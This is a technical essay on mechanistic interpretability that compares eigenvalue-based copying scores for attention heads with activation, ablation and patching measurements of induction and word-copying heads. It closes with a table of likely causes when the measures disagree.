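*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* applies rank tests to 20 relations between tokens, including copying, copying names, and mapping countries to their capitals. For each relation, the researchers collected pairs of single tokens and counted how often the second token's logit was among the k that the first token raises most. For copying, both tokens in a pair are the same. The researchers also calculated a suppressive version of every score by reversing the sign of M.

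They used a stricter cutoff for copying than for other relations. In GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and the Pythia models, a head had to raise a token's own logit more than any other token's. In the Llama-3.1 models, the token's own logit only had to be among the three raised most, because their vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of each word. They counted a head as performing a relation if it succeeded on at least 15% of the pairs, so a copying head can fail on up to 85% of them. They chose this threshold after comparing several with the scores of randomly initialised heads.

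To test whether these scores reflect what heads do on actual text, the researchers gave Llama-3.1 8B short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at which tokens each head promoted at the last word. With attention restricted to that word, the correlation between the two scores across heads was 0.76 for copying and 0.95 for copying names. When the heads attended normally, it was 0.73 and 0.95.

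They also disabled up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for each relation in Pythia 12B. Accuracy fell from 100% to 24% on a name-copying task and from 100% to 68% on a general copying task. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left both at 100%. On control tasks involving other relations, disabling the name-copying heads barely changed accuracy, while disabling the general copying heads lowered it from 95% to 88%.

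This is good evidence that top-k scores identify heads the model relies on for copying, but weaker evidence about any individual head, because the researchers disabled many at once. The method also picked out all the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small. It found another 25 previously unreported heads in that model with similar functions, such as copying names or naming capitals. Some of these may only become active in other tasks.

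### Dividing by embedding norms

Tokens with long embeddings or unembeddings tend to have large entries in M, whether or not the head treats them specially. To find the tokens a head affects most, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* therefore compares the length of each token's embedding before and after multiplication by W_OV. In GPT-2 XL, the resulting sets of tokens and the sets obtained from the largest entries of M shared, on average, only 1% of their combined members.

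For self-logits, we can divide out both lengths:

normalised self-logit = M_jj / (|e_j| |u_j|)

This correction was used to examine the head that scored 0.615 in a character-level model trained on Nietzsche's writings. Many characters had high self-logits, and dividing by the norms made the copying clearer.

Dividing each self-logit by the length of its token's unembedding vector can't change its sign, so the share of positive values stays the same. But it can change the mean and the order of the tokens. Top-k recovery requires dividing every row of M by the length of that row's unembedding vector.

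Dividing by both lengths is appropriate for testing whether a head returns a token's direction, but for measuring the head's effect on predictions, it is better to correct only for the embedding length. Layer normalisation already removes much of the variation in embedding length before a head reads the stream, whereas unembedding lengths directly affect the model's predictions. In the three-token example, suppose that the common spelling gets twice as large a boost because its unembedding is twice as long. Dividing by the lengths would then give the two spellings equal scores, even though the common one gets the larger boost.

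The character-level model's author abandoned the eigenvectors because each one mixes many tokens, so no single number can cancel their norms. But we can apply the correction before calculating the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, by normalising every embedding and unembedding. For the score, this means using

G = Σ_j e_j u_jᵀ / (|e_j| |u_j|)

in W_V G W_O, which is the same as giving each token a weight of 1/(|e_j| |u_j|). Comparing the result with the ordinary score shows how much the score depends on vector lengths.

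### A copying head that suppresses closing brackets

The character-level head also shows that a single score can hide exceptions. Attending to an opening bracket raises the logit of another opening bracket, as expected of a copying head, but attending to a closing bracket lowers the logit of another closing bracket. The score is still positive, at 0.615, because it depends on the sum of all the self-logits, and those of the other characters outweigh the negative one.

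The off-diagonal entries suggest a reason for the exception. Attending to an opening bracket raises the closing bracket's value by 0.556, while attending to a closing bracket lowers the opening bracket's value. This looks like part of a mechanism for completing brackets, since an opening bracket creates the need for a closing one and a closing bracket removes it. A rank test with the closing bracket as the target could detect the link from one bracket to the other, but the eigenvalue score and the four measures of self-copying would not.

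Individual entries are easy to overinterpret, though. The quotation mark had the highest self-logit, at 0.594, so the author suspected that the head had learned to close quotations. On a few test sentences, however, the head mostly attended to whatever character had followed the current one earlier in the text. When the author replaced "cat" with "dog", the head's attention moved from the "a" to the "o". The head was an induction head, and the quotation mark was one of the characters it copied most strongly.

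The bracket hypothesis failed for a similar reason. In "A (B (C) D", only the first opening bracket is unclosed, but the head attended more to the second. Its OV circuit could help to close brackets, but its attention doesn't distinguish unclosed brackets from closed ones.

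## Checking the score against the running model

The self-logits come from the same matrix as the eigenvalue score, so a head can pass both tests and still never copy anything when the model processes text. We have to run the model to find out whether the head copies.

Let x_s be the residual stream at position s, normalised as the head's layer reads it, and let u_y be the unembedding vector of token y. If no later layer changed the head's output, position s would add

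A_is · u_yᵀ W_O W_V x_s / σ_i

to the logit of y at position i. A_is is the attention from i to s, and σ_i is the number by which the final layer normalisation divides the stream at i. A self-logit M_jj is the special case where the head attends only to token j, the stream there holds nothing but the embedding of j, the scale is 1, and y is also j.

Real text rarely matches this case. An OV circuit that copies has no effect if the QK circuit never makes the head attend to a useful token. By the middle of a model, x_s may hold more than the token itself, such as the previous token, the meaning of a whole word or a fact from earlier in the text. The scale σ_i varies between positions. The formula also omits the later layers, which can cancel the head's output, transform it or move it to another position.

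### A copying score from activations

Olsson and colleagues measured copying with a test that takes the first two of these factors into account:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones, and run the model on them.
2. Multiply the vector that the head adds to the residual stream by the unembedding, which gives the head's direct effect on every logit.
3. Subtract the average effect, so that raising all logits equally doesn't count.
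4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the tokens whose logits rise.
5. Compare the rise of the attended token with the rise of all the tokens in the sample.
6. Rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1, and average over 10 samples.

According to Olsson and colleagues, the ratio in step 5 runs from 0, if the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, if it raises only the attended one. A maximum of 0.5 makes sense if the denominator is the attended token's rise plus the total rise for the sample, which counts the attended token twice. Dividing by the total alone would give a maximum of 1. On that reading, if the attended token rises by 3 and the total rise for the sample is 4, the ratio is 3/(3 + 4) = 3/7 and the rescaled score is 4 · 3/7 − 1 ≈ 0.71.

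A score of 0 therefore means something different here than it does for the eigenvalue score. A head that raises tokens at random gives the attended token 1/25 of the total on average and so scores about −0.85. The attended token needs a third of the total for the head to score 0. A head that suppresses the token it attends to scores −1, so this test barely distinguishes suppression from random behavior. The eigenvalue score distinguishes them clearly because it is −1 for suppression and about 0 for a random head.

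The test also ignores tokens outside the sample. Consider an idealised weekday head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the day it attends to and 1.5 to the next day's. Its eigenvalue score is 0.32. Twenty-five random tokens will rarely include two consecutive days, so "Monday" would usually account for the whole logit rise within the sample, and the head would score close to 1 on this test. Agreement between the two scores doesn't rule out succession, which requires checking the whole vocabulary.

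Anyone who reimplements the test has to decide how to handle attention spread across several tokens. Suppose a head attends equally to five tokens and copies each one perfectly. In the head's combined output, each token gets only a fifth of the rise, for a score of −0.33. If we calculate the effect of each source position separately, each token gets the whole rise from its own position and the score is 1. It is unclear from the published description of the test which version the researchers used. Elsewhere in the paper, they calculate effects separately for each source position, which is also closer to what the columns of M represent.

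They acknowledge that they forgot to put a start-of-sequence token before the random tokens, which gave abnormally low scores to some heads that match earlier text in real data. Many heads attend to this token when there is nothing to match.

### How well the two scores agree

Olsson and colleagues plotted this score against the eigenvalue ratio for each head in small attention-only models and found that the two correlate well, but they give no correlation coefficient. They also don't specify whether "the OV matrix of each head" means W_OV or the full matrix M.

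These models are close to the ideal case for a score based on weights. They have no MLPs, and their induction heads form in the last layer, so only the final layer normalisation and the unembedding come after those heads. The plot is good evidence that the eigenvalue ratio tracks direct copying under these conditions. It can't show what later layers do with a head's output, because the activation score also applies the unembedding directly to that output.

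Larger models are much further from the ideal. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads form before the halfway point, so a dozen or more layers can act on their output. Scores are also less sharply distributed in the full-size models than in the small ones, so a cutoff that cleanly separates copying heads in a small model may not work in a large one. In both small and full-size models, heads that attend to the token induction would predict are more likely to have a positive copying score, and the link is strongest for the heads that do this most. But both of these measurements come from activations, and the researchers report no comparison with eigenvalues for the full-size models.

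They validated their attention measurement in a similar way. They weighted each earlier head's token-matching matrix by how much the head attended to the previous token, added up the matrices and took the trace. This trace correlates well with the measured attention in small models. Unlike the eigenvalue ratio, it depends on the scale of the model's weights. The plotted traces visibly bent when the researchers changed the weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, after about 5 billion tokens.

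### Direct effects and the effect of removing a head

A direct effect on the logits doesn't show that the model needs the head. To test whether it does, researchers usually ablate the head (replace its output with zeros or an average) or patch it (replace its output with its output on a different text).

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in their small models more than 50,000 times. In the version they mainly report, they set a head's output to zero and froze all attention patterns. In an attention-only model, this is the same as subtracting from the logits every term that contains the head, so the result is easy to interpret.

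Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can shift the input of some neurons enough to break them, even if the head did nothing useful. Or an MLP may rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing one has little effect. The researchers didn't run ablations on the full-size models, and they describe their evidence about induction heads in those models as correlational.

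In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing only the attention scores of heads in two-layer attention-only models with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The induction head's OV circuit copied tokens, including some that were only similar in meaning.

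Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) compared direct effects with ablation in larger models in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They hid a fact in a long text and asked a question whose answer requires understanding the fact rather than matching its words. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote the name "Yuki". The column of M for a piece of "Eiffel Tower" can't predict this, because the link to Yuki exists only in that text.

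Their score uses the formula for direct effects, with the correct answer as y. They add up the contributions from the hidden fact and subtract those from an equally long stretch of average text elsewhere. To ablate a head, they replace its query with an average one. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0. Ablating the 50 heads that ranked highest on a literal-copying test reduced it only to 0.292.

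Part of this advantage comes from comparing the fact with the rest of the text. When the researchers kept that comparison but scored heads by attention alone, the overlap fell to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only score did better at some sizes. Ablating its top 20 heads left an overlap of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the logit-based score.

Some heads contribute to the correct answer mainly from other parts of the text. Ablating the most extreme of these did almost no harm, so a large contribution to the correct logit isn't enough to make a head important. The ten heads with the largest direct effects and the ten with the largest effects when patched individually had only two heads in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their top heads as important collectively, and the same caution applies to a list of heads with high copying scores.

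### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

Feucht and colleagues used patching to separate the two kinds of copying head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. To find token-copying heads, they gave a model a list of random tokens twice, cutting off the second copy just before one of its tokens. They then replaced the first copy with other random tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. At the last position of this altered text, they replaced one head's output with its output from the intact text. The head's token-copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of the token that should come next in the intact text.

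For word-copying heads, the researchers end the first list with a name or phrase of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The second list ends with "w", and they patch the head one position earlier, on the last random token. They then measure whether "ax" becomes more likely after "w". A head that copies only the next token would promote "w", which is already in the text, so a head that raises the probability of "ax" may be carrying the whole word. The score is an average over 1,024 names and phrases.

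This could also detect heads that copy several tokens in a row, regardless of meaning. To check, the researchers measured how much heads promote the second of two random tokens. In every model, the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for names and phrases.

Across heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Word-copying heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

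Attention correlated only moderately with the causal scores. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation was 0.63 between a head's token-copying score and its attention to the next token, and 0.44 between its word-copying score and its attention to the last token of the coming word. Both correlations already use attention weighted by the length of the value vectors, which discounts attention to unimportant positions.

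A single head's effect can be tiny. The best word-copying head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by an average of 0.0011, roughly ten times as much as the runner-up. Groups of heads had much clearer effects. The researchers took the outputs of 80 word-copying heads while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese.

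With either kind of head ablated, the model could still copy lists of ordinary English words, because the remaining kind could copy them. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't copy. The token-copying test avoids this problem by using random tokens, which only verbatim copying can reproduce.

The separation is less clear in some models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating word-copying heads also harmed the copying of nonsense tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token-copying heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two functions may still be partly fused because Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion.

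### What an eigenvalue score could detect of word copying

The word-copying score measures a path that M doesn't contain. At the patched position, the head's direct effect is only on the logits for the next token. The score is based on the token after that, so a later attention head has to carry the information forward. A head could therefore have a high word-copying score whatever its eigenvalues are.

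The input is also a problem. These heads read a word from its last token, but the raw embedding of the "ane" in "windowpane" contains little information about windows. Earlier layers combine the word's tokens and store its meaning at that last position. The first MLP can't do this alone because it processes each position separately.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, show that the OV matrices do carry meaning when applied to the right input. They summed the W_OV matrices of the 80 best word-copying heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the result to vectors taken from the middle of the running model at the last token of each word. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest vector should be the one for Beijing. On capital cities, this worked 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. Summing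 the matrices of token-copying heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

The researchers put a phrase such as "You will have to pay in" before each currency. Accuracy was much lower without it, possibly because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as a currency on its own. A token-to-token matrix has only one column for "real", so it can't distinguish the currency from the word's other meanings.

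A token-based score may still detect these heads. For words that are single tokens, the embedding may already contain much of the meaning. If a head promotes the word along with its synonyms and translations, the group will have a positive eigenvalue. The ablations support this a little, since the division of labour between the two kinds of head was weaker for single-token words, though still visible.

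One could also calculate a score for words instead of tokens. Run the model on n words in a suitable context, record the stream that the head reads at each word's last token, subtract the average, and make the results the columns of a matrix H. The copying formula then applies to the eigenvalues of

W_V H Hᵀ W_O

This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Hᵀ W_O W_V H, whose entries measure how strongly the head's output for one word points towards the vector of another. A high score would mean that the head tends to write back the word it reads. The test relies on later layers recognising a word by the same vector, so it would miss a head that moves the meaning into another subspace, as previous-token heads do with tokens.

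### Do heads that look like induction heads matter?

Several studies have examined whether heads with the right attention pattern matter to a model's performance. They selected heads by behaviour rather than by eigenvalues, but their results are also relevant to weight-based scores, which provide even less information about importance.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, show that attention and copying do not always occur together. They trained two one-billion-parameter models, one normally and the other while ignoring its errors on any token that completes a pair seen earlier in the text. This removed the reward for inductive copying on 31.7% of the training tokens, and accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than in the normal model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference at 5,000 steps,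 when they made the comparison.

Some heads in the second model still attended to the token that induction would predict. Of the ten heads that attended to it most, six lowered its probability, as did two of the top ten in the normal model. A test of attention alone would label all of these as induction heads, so Ji-An and colleagues' additional requirement of a positive copying score is useful.

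The second model remained about as good as the normal model at tasks where the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. Its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Part of the normal model's success had come from copying answers out of the examples, and when none of the examples shared the correct answer, its accuracy was 15.1%, compared with 22.1% for the second model.

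The choice of task also explains much of the disagreement over ablations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. It covers twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups overlap little, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. In models above one billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples about as much as ablating random heads did.

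Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this improvement more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in larger models. Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, so a model that has lost its copying heads should benefit less from a long context.

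A strong signature doesn't guarantee a large effect, either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training data of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than without the extra data. They then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on simple tasks with examples. In the largest model trained only on natural text, accuracy fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% after ablating random heads. In the versions with added sequences, it fell by 8.7% to 14.5%. Those models may have had more heads that could replace the ablated ones.

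The results for the smallest model are harder to interpret. In the version trained on natural text, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy by 22.6%, but ablating random heads raised it by 17.0%. Since ablating random heads can change accuracy this much, a drop of a few per cent is weak evidence that the ablated heads contribute to accuracy.

MLPs also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction attention scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small models, compared with about 0.011 by chance. In Pythia-70m, ablating the best induction head reduced a measure of copying by 1.41, but ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. Across the eight models, the strength of the best head didn't reliably predict how much a model gained from context (rank correlation 0.57, p = 0.139).

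*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares the sets of components that automated searches select for different inputs. In every Pythia model above 70 million parameters, heads that attend to the answer token were overrepresented among the components common to all the sets. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 of these heads were in every set.

These findings are consistent if induction heads matter mainly for copying and much less for other tasks that have examples in the prompt. A causal test of a high copying score should therefore use a task that requires copying, such as predicting repeated random tokens, and ablate enough heads that the others can't make up for them.

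### When the measures disagree

The table lists common disagreements between the eigenvalue score and measurements of the running model, along with their most likely causes. Other causes are possible.

| Eigenvalue score | Running model | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The head barely changes any logit | The head is weak, and the score ignores scale | Compare the size of its output with that of other heads |
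| High | It rarely raises tokens from the text | Its attention rests on the start token or on unhelpful positions | Force it to attend to one token at a time |
| High | It attends to a token but promotes others | Earlier layers have changed what it reads | Replace the embeddings with stream vectors from real text |
| High | It promotes the same few tokens whatever it attends to | One strong direction dominates the score | Centre W_U, then check the singular values and top-k recovery |
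| High | It raises the attended token, but ablating it changes nothing | Other heads replace it, or later layers cancel its output | Ablate groups of heads on repeated random tokens |
| Near zero | It raises the attended token in random samples | It promotes successors too, or copies some tokens and suppresses others | Plot the eigenvalues and score subsets of tokens |
| Near zero or negative | Patching it restores verbatim copying | It copies into another subspace, and later layers finish the job | Replace W_U with the matrix through which a later head reads |
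| Near zero | Patching it promotes later tokens of a word | It copies meanings rather than tokens | Calculate the score from word vectors |
| Negative | It attends like an induction head | It suppresses the token it attends to | Check whether that token's logit is among those that fall most |
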